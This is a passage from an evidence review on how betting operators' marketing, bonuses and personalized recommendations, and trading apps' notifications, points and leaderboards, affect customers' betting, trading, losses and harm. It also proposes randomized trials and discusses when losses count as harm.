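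The 40% who opted out may have been lighter bettors from the start. Unsubscribing takes more work for people with several accounts, who also tend to bet more. The published comparison with the control group shows similar ages and PGSI scores, but it leaves out the number of accounts and the amount staked. 70% of controls bet on races every week, against 59% of those who opted out, although weekly sports betting was more common among those who opted out.

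If opting out had no effect, this bias alone would have to produce the gaps in the table. Assuming 40% of controls would have sent proof if asked, the other 60% would need to place about one and a half times as many bets as that 40%, stake twice as much, and report more than four times as many harms. The difference in bets is easy to believe, but the difference in harms is much less plausible, because the shares at moderate risk or worse were close, at 49% of those who opted out and 54% of controls. Dropout could explain most of the fall in bets, but probably not all of the fall in harms. The researchers could have avoided this bias by surveying everyone and comparing people by assigned group, whether or not they unsubscribed.

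The harm result has a different weakness. It relies on self-reports, and everyone in the opt-out group knew they had opted out. Rockloff and colleagues acknowledge that taking part may have given people the idea of a temporary break. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the two weeks, as it would if people's resolve to take a break wore off, but the narrowing was not statistically significant in one of the two models that tested it. The gaps in money and harms did not narrow significantly.

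Two weeks is also too short to show whether people return to their old habits, and the surveys didn't ask whether they had moved to slots or lotteries. People willing to give up offers may respond differently from people who want to keep them. The researchers had not registered an analysis plan in advance. Some people in the opt-out group may still have received messages from affiliates (firms that operators pay to refer customers), which would probably make the measured effect too small rather than too large.

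This is moderate evidence that direct marketing increases betting and short-term harm among regular bettors. The researchers have made stronger claims in public than in the journal, where they describe the analysis as exploratory. In the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* (2026), Rockloff calls it "clear evidence", and his co-author Philip Newall says he sees no reason why television and social media advertising, which the trial did not test, would not have similar effects.

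### The effect of one more message

The experiment was part of a larger project in which Hing and colleagues analyzed 4,020 survey responses, each covering 48 hours, from 814 people. People bet more in periods when they received more messages. Each additional message from an operator was associated with increases of 0.03 in bets (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.04), 0.14 in money staked (0.11 to 0.16) and 0.03 in harms (0.02 to 0.04), again on compressed scales. For someone who would otherwise stake A$20 over two days, that corresponds to about A$4 more per message.

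These figures are much weaker evidence of cause than the trial. The model gives each person their own baseline but does not fully separate changes within one person from differences between people, so some of the association may arise because operators message heavy bettors more often. The model also does not adjust for weekends. Bets and messages fall within the same 48 hours, so a bet may have come first and prompted the message.

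The results for phone calls show how misleading such associations can be. Each additional call was associated with fewer bets and less money staked. Calls may put people off betting, but operators told the researchers that they contact inactive customers to win them back. If they do this by phone, the people who get calls will be those who have been betting less, even if every call gets them to bet more than they otherwise would.

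Receiving any operator message was more strongly associated with both money staked and harms among bettors at moderate risk or worse than among other bettors. These bettors may be more responsive to marketing, or operators may message them when they are already betting heavily. The experiment drew on the same pool of bettors, so the two analyses do not independently confirm each other.

### Bonus bets

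*Impact of Wagering Inducements on the Gambling Behaviors, Cognitions, and Emotions* (Challet-Bouju, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2020) reports the best trial of bonuses. In France, 171 regular online gamblers played their usual games at a research center, using their own accounts and money. Midway through the session, some received a surprise credit of €10, €50, €100 or €200, while the rest received nothing.

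People without a credit staked €17 on average. The averages in the other groups were €33, €37, €37 and €41, in order of the size of the credit, but only the two largest credits made a statistically significant difference. The credits had no significant effect on how long people played or how much they enjoyed it, but those given €200 reported a greater loss of control. Gamblers at moderate risk staked nine of the eleven most extreme amounts, though the credits' effect on this group was not significantly different in the formal test.

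The lack of extra enjoyment counts somewhat against the industry's view that customers who bet more are getting more entertainment, although a test this small could easily miss a modest increase. The money results are harder to interpret. The €200 group staked only €23 more than the people who got no credit, so even if they lost all of the extra stake, they would have lost much less than the credit was worth. The researchers transferred the credit as money through a bank e-card, whereas a real bonus bet often requires more betting. The study also left out problem gamblers and ended a session if someone staked far more than usual, which may have hidden the largest effects. The study provides moderate evidence that a large credit increases stakes within a session, but none about losses over months.

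Hing and colleagues also compared types of offer. People who used matched stakes and bonuses on multi-bets, the Australian name for parlays, tended to place more bets, stake more and experience more harm. This is weak evidence that the offers were the cause, because using one normally means placing a bet. In interviews for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, bettors who were not in treatment described working out whether a bonus was worth taking, while people seeking treatment said they jumped at them. If this difference holds more widely, the effect on some customers will be much larger than the average.

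### Personalized recommendations against generic ones

All of the evidence so far concerns marketing messages in general. Operators personalize some of them, but neither trial compared a personalized offer with a generic one.

The closest comparison comes from fantasy sports, in which players pay to enter a contest, pick a team of real athletes and compete for a share of the prize money. *Personalized Contest Recommendation in Fantasy Sports* (Srilakshmi, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Indian company Dream11 that ranks contests for each player. The model learns from pairs of contests in which the player joined one more often than the other. Training penalizes the model unless it scores the contest joined more often higher by a set margin. Its inputs include the entry fees each player has recently paid and the prizes she has won.

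Dream11 tested the system for six weeks with about a million players in each group. One group got no recommendations, another saw contests ranked by prize money, and two others saw personalized rankings from different models. The researchers report that their system, which was trained to predict which contests people would join, increased both the number of contests joined and gross gaming revenue. In fantasy sports, that revenue is normally entry fees minus prizes, so an increase means that players as a group lost more before bonuses.

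This trial is fairly strong evidence that personalized recommendations can increase a company's takings, although the evidence comes from its own employees. It is only indirect evidence about sportsbooks, where customers bet against the operator. The researchers measured business outcomes, so the trial cannot show whether the extra losses fell on people who could afford them. No comparable published trial seems to exist for a sportsbook's suggested parlays or an online casino's choice of games.

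In a similar test of offers at MGM, Nair and colleagues built a model to predict how each customer would respond to promotions, which included hotel rooms and meals as well as gambling credits. They compared it with the company's existing targeting in a randomized trial of about two million people. Each dollar spent on promotions brought in about 20 cents more under the new model, mostly because it moved offers from people who would have played anyway to people whose behavior the offers would change. But the existing system also chose offers based on customers' past play, so the trial compared two targeting methods, and it measured only profit.

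The Australian surveys contain the only direct figures on personalized betting messages and harm. In each survey, Hing and colleagues asked people who had received messages from operators whether none, some or most of the messages used personal information or betting history. Across 1,917 responses from 615 people, more personalization was associated with more bets, higher stakes and more harm. But this analysis did not adjust for the number of messages, and operators know most about the customers who bet most. Respondents also had to guess which messages were personalized, and an offer on a popular team can look personal even if everyone received it.

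No published trial appears to have compared personalized with generic betting offers and measured harm to customers, so the evidence does not show how much of the 67% fall in harms was due to personalization. The effect of personalization could be large, since a model can choose the customers and offers that produce the biggest response. It could also be small if offers work mostly by reminding people to bet.

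### Message timing

The evidence on timing is even weaker. Australian operators told Hing and colleagues that they send emails to build anticipation for an event, then text offers shortly before it starts to create urgency. An earlier week-long survey of about 200 bettors, summarized in *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet*, found a pattern consistent with this: emails were associated with intentions to bet, and texts with actual spending. But if operators save texts for the last few hours before a game, we cannot tell whether the text, its timing or the game itself led people to bet.

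Betting operators could test how their marketing affects losses with a micro-randomized trial, a design already used in health research. In such a trial, an app repeatedly randomizes whether a person gets a message at a given moment, then records what they do next. *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* (2022) sets out a trial of this kind for messages that help people resist gambling. Whenever an operator's system was about to send an offer within an hour of a large loss, it could delay half of those offers, chosen at random, until the following afternoon. If the immediate offers were followed by larger losses over the next week than the delayed ones, the timing would be the cause.

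### A test an operator could run

An operator could answer most of these questions with four groups chosen at random from all customers it is allowed to market to. The first would get no marketing, the second generic offers at fixed times, the third personalized offers at the same times, and the fourth personalized offers at times set by the system. The three groups that get offers should receive the same number of messages and the same average bonus value, because differences in either could affect the results. Comparing the second and third groups would then show the effect of personalized content, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of personalized timing.

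The operator should randomly assign customers to groups before its model selects anyone, and keep them in those groups even if they unsubscribe or close their accounts. The test should last at least six months, so it covers more than one sport and gives any early change time to fade. An outside body should hold the analysis plan and the list of assignments. The test should exclude anyone who has asked to stop gambling.

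| Outcome to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Net loss, with bonuses at cash value | Total stakes can rise while customers come out ahead from bonuses |
| Stakes multiplied by hold | This estimates losses with much less luck in the figure |
| Losses among the heaviest losers in each group | An average can hide a large effect on a few people |
| Repeat deposits after losses, canceled withdrawals and declined cards | These may change sooner than a survey score |
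| PGSI score, reported harms and enjoyment, from a random sample | Account data do not show distress, debt or pleasure |
| Betting with other companies, from surveys or bank records | Customers may simply have moved their bets |

A company that has already tested a targeting model on real customers, as DraftKings did, could collect the account data at little extra cost, but the survey would be expensive. If 3% of customers in one group scored 8 or more on the PGSI, the company would need about 5,400 completed surveys per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 4% in another. It should also offer every group the same payment for responding and follow up with customers who don't respond. Otherwise, the test could have the same dropout problem as the Australian trial.

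A test by a single company would still miss its customers' betting with other operators. Nearly 60% of the Australian bettors in the larger survey had accounts with more than one operator. If one company stopped sending such customers offers, they would keep getting them from its rivals. The test could then overstate the effect on their total betting if they moved their bets to a rival, or understate the harm that all the offers do together. A regulator could solve this by having every licensed operator withhold marketing from the same randomly chosen people.

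## Testing whether trading-app prompts increase trading, risk and losses

More trading does not by itself make a customer worse off, so to show that a prompt is harmful, researchers have to show that it changes what people do and that the change leaves them poorer or exposes them to more risk than they wanted. Regulators in Britain and Canada have run randomized experiments on simulated apps to test whether prompts change behavior. Evidence on whether such changes harm customers comes mostly from real accounts, where researchers could not assign prompts at random.

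### The British experiment

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, ran the largest of these experiments. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports on 9,140 people from an online panel, about half of whom used trading apps. Each person received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, and divided them among three funds and six companies' shares. For the next five minutes, participants could trade on the app or switch to a typing task that paid 1p for each short code they copied correctly. They kept their earnings from both.

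All nine investments had the same expected growth, 4% a minute or about 22% over the five minutes, but three had prices as volatile as a cryptocurrency's. After the first allocation, each trade cost 2% of its value. The best plan was therefore to invest everything at the start, leave it alone and type.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a plain app or to an app with one digital engagement practice. In one version, prices flashed red or green as they moved. In another, a notification about a share's recent gains or losses popped up every 15 seconds, even during the typing task. A third version had a leaderboard that ranked participants' returns against those of earlier traders. The last version gave points for most purchases, and more points gave a better chance of winning £10. Because there were so many participants, a place in that draw was worth only about 0.1p.

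| Outcome (plain app) | Flashing prices | Notifications | Leaderboard | Points and prize draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades made (13.6) | No clear change | +11% | No clear change | +12% |
| Shares bought (150) | No clear change | +8% | +6% | +7% |
| Share of trades in the riskiest investments (36%) | No clear change | +3.5 points | No clear change | +2 points |
| Riskiest investments in final portfolio (30%) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
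| Codes typed (15.1) | −8% | −25% | −15% | −20% |
| Starting money left uninvested (26%) | No clear change | +2.8 points | −2.8 points | No clear change |
| Trading return (22.3%) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

"No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant. The FCA's summary gives the rise in risky trades with notifications as 8%, but 3.5 percentage points on a base of 36% is nearly 10%. Some of that rise may be due to the design, because the notifications never mentioned the low-risk funds. The points didn't favor any investment, yet they also shifted trades toward the riskiest ones.

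The lack of an effect on returns is weak evidence that the prompts were harmless. Each extra trade was associated with a return about 0.1 points lower, so the 1.5 extra trades in the notification group would have lowered its return by less than 0.2 points. That is much smaller than the margin of error on the group's return, which was nearly 2 points either way.

The clearest loss was in the typing task, where people who got notifications earned 3.8p less. That is about 5% of the roughly 76p that someone on the plain app made from trading and typing together. People who got notifications also held more cash. In a market growing by 22%, this could have cost them up to 0.6 points of return, several times the cost of their extra trades. People who saw the leaderboard held less cash, which could have gained them up to about 0.3p, but they earned 2.2p less from typing. These secondary results are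 less certain because the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons.

Some groups reacted much more than the average. Among the 13% of participants who got at most one of three basic finance questions right, the leaderboard increased trades by about 28% and flashing prices by about 16%, while neither had much effect on everyone else. Notifications increased women's trades by about 17% and men's by under 5%. People aged 18 to 34 ended with riskier portfolios under every feature except flashing prices. The researchers tested six traits against four features and two outcomes, for a total of 48 comparisons. Two or three would look significant by chance, and at least eight did, so some of these differences are probably real. The difference by financial literacy remained after the researchers accounted for age and gender.

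This is strong evidence that such features can change behavior even when trading costs money. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in real apps, because people may risk 50p more freely than their savings, and few brokers send four notifications a minute. The FCA was suitably cautious in public, where its executive director for consumers, Sheldon Mills, said some features "might be pushing consumers towards more frequent or riskier trading", according to Investment Executive.

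### The Ontario experiments

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) describes an earlier test with 2,430 Canadians. They traded six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks, starting with $10,000 in play money, and received up to $1.70 depending on their final balance. One group earned points for each trade, and the points were worth at most about 8 cents in total. That group made 39% more trades than the control group.

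Gathergood and colleagues suggest that their effect was smaller because they charged fees for trading. Trading was free in the Ontario test, so collecting points cost participants nothing and trading for them was not a mistake. The FCA's 12% is therefore better evidence that points can lead people to act against their own interests. Final balances in Ontario were similar in all groups, as the researchers expected without fees.

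Another group saw a list of the most-traded stocks. They did not trade more, but the listed stocks made up 50% of the value they traded, compared with 44% in the control group. A broker that counted only trades would miss this effect.

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited* (2024) repeated the exercise with 3,509 people and four new features. Three promoted the same stocks each week in different ways. A social feed showed invented posts from other users, a table showed how many users were buying and selling each stock, and a copy-trading page showed the exact trades of a "high performing" user. The share of trading in promoted stocks was 12% higher with the feed and 18% higher with copy trading, while the table made no difference. The researchers think people followed the guidance that took the least effort to use. Neither the feed nor copy trading increased the number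 of trades.

The fourth feature, a leaderboard, reduced trades by 14%, although the researchers expected an increase. People near the top or bottom traded less than those in the middle. In the FCA's test, a leaderboard had no clear effect on the number of trades. Regulators therefore have little basis for treating all leaderboards as a cause of overtrading.

Copy trading could have a larger effect in real apps, because participants in Ontario had to enter each trade by hand, while many platforms copy trades automatically. But it is unclear whether copying makes people worse off. The Ontario Securities Commission cites an analysis of 28 million trades on a social trading platform, in which 84% of copied trades made money, compared with 59% of independent ones. Copied trades gained 0.177% on average when they won and lost 0.9% when they lost. Independent trades gained 0.183% and lost 0.38%.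 These figures imply an average gain of about 0.005% per copied trade and an average loss of about 0.05% per independent trade. However, the frequent small wins from copying could give customers a false sense of safety, since losing copied trades lost more than twice as much on average as losing independent ones.

### Robinhood's "Top Movers" list

*Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence from real accounts on how a list of stocks in an app affects trading. It uses public counts of how many Robinhood customers held each stock between May 2018 and August 2020. The app displayed a "Top Movers" list of the 20 stocks whose prices had changed most, in either direction, since the previous day's close. Other websites usually list gainers and losers separately and give gainers more prominence. Robinhood customers bought both big gainers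 and big losers heavily, whereas other retail investors preferred the gainers.

Robinhood left companies worth less than $300 million off the list. The researchers compared companies just above and just below that cutoff whose prices had moved by similar amounts. Those above it gained more owners on Robinhood. Since a company worth $310 million is otherwise much like one worth $290 million, this is strong evidence that the list itself led people to buy, at least for companies of about that size.

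The researchers then measured returns after Robinhood customers rushed into a stock. Each day, they picked out the 0.5% of stocks with the largest percentage increase in owners, which gave almost 5,000 cases. Over the next month, these stocks fell by 4.7% on average after allowing for the market. Losses were larger after more intense rushes. Stocks whose owners increased by at least 10% in a day lost 1.8%, while the 45 whose owners increased by at least 750% lost 19.6%.

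These losses do not show how much the list cost customers, because people also crowd into stocks after news or Reddit posts. The losses appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion, and Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood customers as a whole did not reliably do worse than standard benchmarks. That result is compatible with the losses if most of the customers' money was in other stocks or was invested at calmer times. The data count holdings and do not track individual accounts, so the researchers could not identify who bought at the peak or how much they lost.

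### Push messages at a CFD broker

*Attention triggers and investors' risk-taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2022) uses the trading records of 243,617 customers of a broker that sells contracts for difference (CFDs), on which most retail accounts lose money. The records run from January 2016 to March 2018. In February 2017, the broker began sending short messages about stocks that had moved sharply or were about to report earnings. In a typical message, the broker gave a stock's ticker and said its shares were down more than 5.2%.

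The researchers compared each recipient's first trade in the stock in the 24 hours after a message with her last trade in the week before it. They compared that change with the change among customers who traded the same stock at the same time without a message. Messages increased leverage by 19 percentage points, so a customer who would have traded at 5 times her stake would instead trade at 5.19 times. If she put down $500 and the stock fell by 10%, she would lose about $260 instead of $250.

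The broker tended to send each message to people who had recently looked up the stock. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without those people, and again with only customers who had never traded the stock. They also compared recipients' behavior with their own behavior after similar price moves before the messages began. The effect persisted each time. Random assignment would still be better, but the broker's choice of recipients probably does not explain the whole result.

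Messages also led to more trading. Arnold and colleagues' estimates add up to about 14 extra trades in the stock per 1,000 first messages. Trading in other stocks didn't change, so the messages seem to have added trades rather than just shifting them from other stocks. Customers received about 80 messages each over 13 months. If later messages worked as well as the first, they led to an average of roughly one extra trade per customer. More than half of these customers never traded, so the active ones would have made more.

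Trades that followed a message did not earn significantly different returns from other trades. The researchers point out that frequent messages could still reduce a customer's total return over time, because each extra trade adds costs.

Leverage increased by about 20 points for men and 7 for women, though the increase for women was not statistically significant. In the FCA experiment, notifications had a larger effect on women's trades than on men's. The two studies measured different behavior in different people, so together they do not show which sex is more susceptible. In both studies, risk-taking increased more among younger people.

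In a 2022 doctoral thesis by Moss, cited by Gathergood and colleagues, alerts about 5% price moves had a larger effect, increasing trading on Robinhood by 25% just after customers received them.

### Trading by phone

Some of the behavior that critics attribute to prompts may come from the phone itself. *Smart(Phone) Investing* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) compared purchases that the same customers of two German banks made in the same month on phones and by other means. On their phones, people bought riskier assets and more lottery-like stocks, which have a small chance of a very large gain, and were more likely to chase recent price moves. Quartz's *Bought a hot stock that turned cold?* puts the increase at 8% for lottery-like stocks and 12% for recent winners. The phone purchases also earned less for the risk involved.

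Comparing the same person's trades on a phone and a computer rules out the explanation that reckless investors prefer phones, but investors may still use whichever device is nearest when they are excited about a stock. Kalda and colleagues found that digital nudges did not mechanically drive their results, and that people who began trading by phone also made riskier purchases on other platforms. Customers might therefore still take more risk on a phone than they did on a computer, even if a broker removed every prompt from its app.

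### How extra trades reduce an account

Suppose a customer has $2,000 and makes 100 round trips a year, each time buying $500 of something and later selling it. If alerts increase her trading by 11%, as in the FCA experiment, she makes 11 more round trips. What they cost her depends mostly on what she trades.

| What she trades | Cost of one $500 round trip | Cost of 11 extra a year | Share of her account |
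|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 share with a one-cent spread | $0.10 | $1.10 | 0.06% |
| CFDs at 0.24%, the cost at the broker Arnold and colleagues studied | $1.20 | $13.20 | 0.7% |
| 50-cent event contracts held to the end, with a one-cent fee | $10 | $110 | 5.5% |
| An option that costs $1.00 to buy and sells for $0.95 | $25 | $275 | 13.8% |

The same 11% increase in trading adds a trivial cost in one product and a serious one in another. In every row, the 100 round trips the customer would have made anyway cost about nine times as much as the extra 11. Turning off alerts would save a CFD trader $13 out of $133, so alerts would account for a small part of her costs unless they had also helped make her an active trader.

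Bad timing can cost more than the spread. If one of her extra purchases is $500 of a small company's stock on a day when Robinhood customers are rushing to buy it, a 4.7% fall over the next month costs her $23.50, which is more than the spread on all 11 extra CFD trades.

She also misses out on returns if she holds cash between trades. If shares return 6 percentage points a year more than cash, keeping $500 out of the market for six months costs her $15 on average. Extra risk may not reduce her average return, but it makes a very bad year more likely. That matters more to someone who will need the $2,000 for rent than to someone with other savings.

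### Information and access to investing

Brokers can argue that alerts give customers useful information. The FCA experiment cannot test this, because its past prices did not help predict future ones and its notifications were useless by design. The Ontario Securities Commission notes that price alerts can help investors whose strategy requires following the market, and many apps let customers choose the stock and price that trigger an alert. The argument is good for alerts that customers set up themselves, but weaker for the CFD broker's messages, which repeated public information about stocks the broker had picked. Recipients who looked up the stock after clicking on a message increased their leverage by about as much as those who did not.

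The other reply is that cheap, simple apps bring people into investing. Barber and colleagues report that half of Robinhood's customers were first-time investors, and that even small costs can keep less wealthy households out of the stock market. Gathergood and colleagues report that customers in Britain opened 1.15 million accounts with four trading apps in the first four months of 2021, nearly twice as many as with all other retail investment platforms combined. Technology can also improve decisions. In *Smart(Phone) Investing*, a set of slides discussing the German study, Reuter (2021) points to evidence that automated advisers help the least sophisticated investors most.

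The benefit of access could be larger than the cost of the prompts. If an app leads someone to invest $2,000 that would otherwise have stayed in cash, and shares again return 6 percentage points a year more than cash, that person gains $120 a year on average. A few extra share trades would cost far less than that, but 100 round trips at the CFD broker's rate would cost the full $120.

None of these studies measured how many people invest because of an app, so they cannot show whether apps as a whole do more good than harm. But the argument that apps widen access to investing mostly supports low fees and easy sign-up, which a broker can offer without sending unrequested alerts. A broker using that argument to defend the alerts would have to show that they persuade people to start investing or stay invested. Gathergood and colleagues say they did not test the effect on sign-ups.

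### Personalized prompts, AI assistants and newer products

None of these studies compared a personalized prompt with a generic one. The FCA and Ontario experiments gave everyone in a group the same feature, although a leaderboard showed each person her own rank. Robinhood's "Top Movers" list depended on prices, not on the customer. The CFD broker came closest to personalization because it chose which customers to message about which stock, though it used standard wording. The researchers had to remove the effect of that choice to measure the effect of the messages, so their results do not show how much a better choice of recipient adds to that effect.

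The Ontario Securities Commission expects a message such as "80% of investors like you are buying ACME" to influence people at least as much as a general list. This is plausible, but the commission's experiments did not test it. A broker could do so with the kind of randomized test proposed above for betting operators, recording costs and losses as well as trades.

The experiments also did not cover AI assistants in brokerage apps. If people follow the guidance that takes the least effort, as the Ontario researchers suggest, an assistant that names a stock and an amount could work much like copy trading. An assistant could also slow people down, for example by explaining the cost of a trade before they place it. The effect would depend on what the broker trains and instructs the assistant to do.

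A more serious gap is that neither the experiments nor the account studies above tested prompts for options or event contracts. These products brought in about two-thirds of Robinhood's trading revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes. An 11% rise in trades costs users far more in these products than in ordinary shares, so even a smaller response to alerts could do more harm.

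### Compulsive trading

In 2022 the FCA surveyed 3,000 customers of five trading apps. Gathergood and colleagues report that users of apps with more engagement features were more likely to trade often, to invest beyond their appetite for risk and to show signs of being at risk of problem gambling. But people who are drawn to gambling may choose apps with more of these features, so we can't tell from the survey whether the features caused these differences.

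The later FCA experiment included a version of the PGSI reworded to ask about investing instead of gambling, for example whether people had invested more than they could afford to lose. Only about 40% of participants answered it. Those with moderate or high scores did not react to the four features significantly more or less than other people. This is weak evidence that the groups react alike, because the test could easily have missed a 20% difference between them, and the features' average effect on trades was at most 12%.

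Other evidence also suggests an overlap with gambling. The Ontario Securities Commission cites research showing that trading falls when lottery jackpots are large, which suggests that some people treat the two as substitutes. In 2021, its researchers reviewed 12 trading platforms and found one that gave new customers a free stock of unpredictable value through a virtual scratch card. Unpredictable rewards build persistent habits in animal experiments and probably contribute to gambling addiction, but a single scratch card at sign-up may not have any such effect on investors.

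A five-minute experiment cannot show whether months of prompts turn an ordinary customer into a compulsive trader. A broker could test this by switching off its unrequested alerts for a random group of customers for a year and asking everyone the reworded PGSI questions at the start and the end. It would also need to record borrowing and repeat deposits after losses.

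## Deciding which losses count as harm

Suppose a test finds that a betting app's offers make the average customer lose $40 more a month. The company can accept that figure and still deny that its customers are worse off, because they may have had $40 worth of fun. Someone has to decide which losses are harmful and which are money customers are glad to spend on betting, and more data on losses can't answer that question.

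### Losses as the price of entertainment

The economic argument known as revealed preference supports the industry's view that losses are the price of entertainment. If someone keeps paying for something when she could spend the money elsewhere, that is good evidence that she values it at least as much as it costs. A season-ticket holder may spend thousands of dollars a year on a losing team that markets to her constantly, yet few people would call her spending harm. Anyone who treats a bettor's losses differently needs a better reason than a personal dislike of betting.

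Bettors do seem to enjoy betting. In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) report that 81% of the frequent bettors they surveyed said betting makes watching sports more fun. *Debunking the 8 Myths About Legal Sports Betting*, a handout in favor of legalization, says most people spend less on betting each month than Netflix costs. This is plausible, because The Blaze's *The myth of the online gambling ‘epidemic’* (2025) gives the median bettor's stakes as $750 over twelve months, which means losing about $6 a month if sportsbooks keep 10% of stakes. The handout also says that only about 1% of the population has a severe gambling problem, and that this share has held steady for decades.

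On this view, personalization helps customers find bets they like, and a bonus lowers the price. Supporters of legal betting also argue that the alternative is often an illegal bookmaker. InGame describes Rotthoff's argument that customers of legal bookmakers can enforce their contracts, and cites an Oxford Economics estimate that 28% of American adults bet through illegal sportsbooks in 2017.

The argument is strong for someone who bets $20 on Sunday's game and knows roughly what the habit costs her. It also rules out the simplest standard, which counts every loss as harm. Researchers at the University of California San Diego followed more than 700,000 online gamblers and found that fewer than 5% of the sports bettors had withdrawn more than they deposited, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Under that standard, more than 95% of customers would count as harmed, which would not help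 distinguish a good system from a bad one.

### When spending stops showing value

Spending is evidence of value only if the customer knows roughly what she is paying, and many bettors may not. In Sacred Heart University's *SHU 2026 Nationwide Sports Gambling Poll Report* (2026), 68.4% of bettors named winning money as a motive and 62.7% named entertainment. One in five Americans calls sports betting an investment (Gioino, *One in five Americans call sports betting an investment*, 2026).

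Even when a bettor holds a mistaken belief, not all of her loss is harm. Suppose she gets $10 of enjoyment from the first $100 she stakes each week and $3 from the next $100, and she loses 7.5 cents per dollar staked. If she knew this, she would stop at $100, having paid $7.50 for $10 of enjoyment. But she thinks she breaks even, so she stakes $200 and pays $15 for $13 of enjoyment. This leaves her $2 behind instead of $2.50 ahead, so the mistake costs her $4.50 a week, less than a third of what she loses.

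Spending is also an unreliable measure of value when people fail to keep to their own plans. *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets* describes a model by the economist Nicholas Barberis in which a gambler enters a casino planning to quit at a certain point, then predictably plays on. The plan appealed to him because it limited his losses, but once he reaches the limit, another bet looks better than leaving. The chapter also cites experiments by Andrade and Iyer in which people's bets differed systematically from the ones they had planned, depending on whether they had just won or lost.

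Addiction is the extreme case. Brown and colleagues cite psychiatric evidence that problem gamblers cannot properly weigh the consequences of betting while they feel the urge to bet. Fischer, a psychiatrist, kept depositing money after she told a betting company that she could not stop. It would be wrong to treat those deposits as proof that she valued the product.

### The experiment with frequent bettors

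Brown and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's betting comes from mistaken beliefs and poor self-control. In spring 2024 they recruited people who bet on sports at least weekly. Of 6,155 who qualified, 444 completed three surveys over two months and connected all their sportsbook accounts to the study, so the researchers could check their answers against every bet they had placed since January. The median participant staked $153 a week, and more than a quarter staked over $1,000.

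In each survey, participants predicted how much they would gain or lose per $100 staked over the next thirty days. On average, they expected to break even but lost $7.50. Bad luck does not explain the gap, because American sportsbooks kept about 9% of stakes in the previous year. At the participants' rate of loss, someone who stakes the median $153 every week and expects to break even loses about $600 a year.

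Participants varied widely around this average. After allowing for luck and careless answers, the researchers estimate that 9% were too pessimistic and 10% overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar. People who bet mostly on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than people who bet on few parlays. This may be because parlays mislead people or because they attract people who already misjudge odds. Participants with less education also made larger errors.

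To measure self-control, the researchers had participants choose between various fixed payments and a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid $6 for every $10 cut from average daily betting over a month, or 2 cents for each dollar not staked. Someone who expects to bet more than she wants to may pay extra for pressure to cut back, while someone content with her betting has no reason to. Participants valued the bonus 12% more than they would have without self-control problems. In their brief for Stanford IFDM, the researchers convert this to 0.7 cents per dollar staked, compared with about 7 cents for overoptimism. One in five participants said they bet too much, but only 2% said they bet because they were unable to stop. Participants also did not systematically underestimate how much they would stake.

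The overoptimism results are strong evidence about frequent bettors, but the self-control results are harder to extend to other customers. Participants were 96% male, 82% had a college degree, and their average PGSI score was 2.9, against 6.8 among weekly sports bettors in a national survey. Brown and colleagues reasonably infer that both biases are larger among weekly bettors nationally. People whose gambling is out of control may also be unwilling to hand over their betting records, so the 0.7-cent figure is weak evidence about the customers of most concern.

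### The implied tax and two failed corrections

If bettors act as though betting were cheaper than it is, a tax can make up the difference. Brown and colleagues calculate that the best single rate would be 4.97 cents per dollar staked, more than twice the average tax of about 2 cents in 2023, and that it would reduce betting by 31%. This rate need not equal the average bias, because a tax matters most for the people who respond to it. A single rate would tax pessimists, who do not make this mistake, and would deliver only about half the benefit of a policy fitted to each bettor.

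The case for this tax has since weakened. Brown and Ohl (2026), in *Tax Design and Incidence in Sports Betting*, used the same estimate of bias to compare a tax on stakes with the usual state tax on sportsbooks' revenue. For each dollar raised, the tax on stakes reduced betting 8.2 times as much as the revenue tax. But counting the costs to bettors and companies, it left society $1.65 worse off per extra dollar raised, compared with 17 cents for the revenue tax. This ranking depends on assuming that an extra bet costs a sportsbook almost nothing to provide. When they assumed ordinary profit margins instead, the tax on stakes did better, so evidence that bettors misjudge the price of betting doesn't by itself show which tax to adopt.

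The researchers also tested two remedies that sportsbooks favor. They showed a random half of participants their past wins and losses, much as DraftKings does in its "My Stat Sheet". This did not improve participants' forecasts on average, because they already remembered their past results fairly well but expected to do better in the future. Separately, the researchers required a random half to choose a weekly betting limit at each sportsbook, although anyone who did not want one could enter $9,999,999. Some chose limits that restricted them, which helped a little. Many who thought they had a self-control problem did not choose such limits, apparently because they were unsure how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks.

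### Engagement and considered preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model how a platform can serve people's impulses against their wishes. In the model, a user's considered preferences take account of later consequences, while her impulses respond to whatever is on the screen. She decides whether to open the app based on her considered preferences, but once she is there, an impulse can keep her going when she would rather stop. The platform observes only how much she uses the app.

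This example is loosely based on the model and uses invented numbers. A woman opens a betting app to place one bet, which is worth $2 more to her than it costs. Each further bet is worth 50 cents less to her than it costs. After every bet, there is some chance that she places another on impulse.

| Version of the app | Chance of another bet | Average bets per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
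| No prompts | 20% | 1.25 | $1.88 |
| Prompts after each bet | 75% | 4 | $0.50 |
| Stronger prompts | 90% | 10 | −$2.50 |

If the company adds prompts, her betting more than triples. She keeps coming back because a visit is still worth 50 cents to her, though that is $1.38 less than before. By revealed preference, the prompts look like an improvement. She would delete the app only with the stronger prompts, assuming she can foresee how her visits will go. A company that waits for customers to leave will therefore miss much of the harm. It also cannot assume that more betting is bad, because it would see the same four bets per visit if it offered four bets that she truly wanted.

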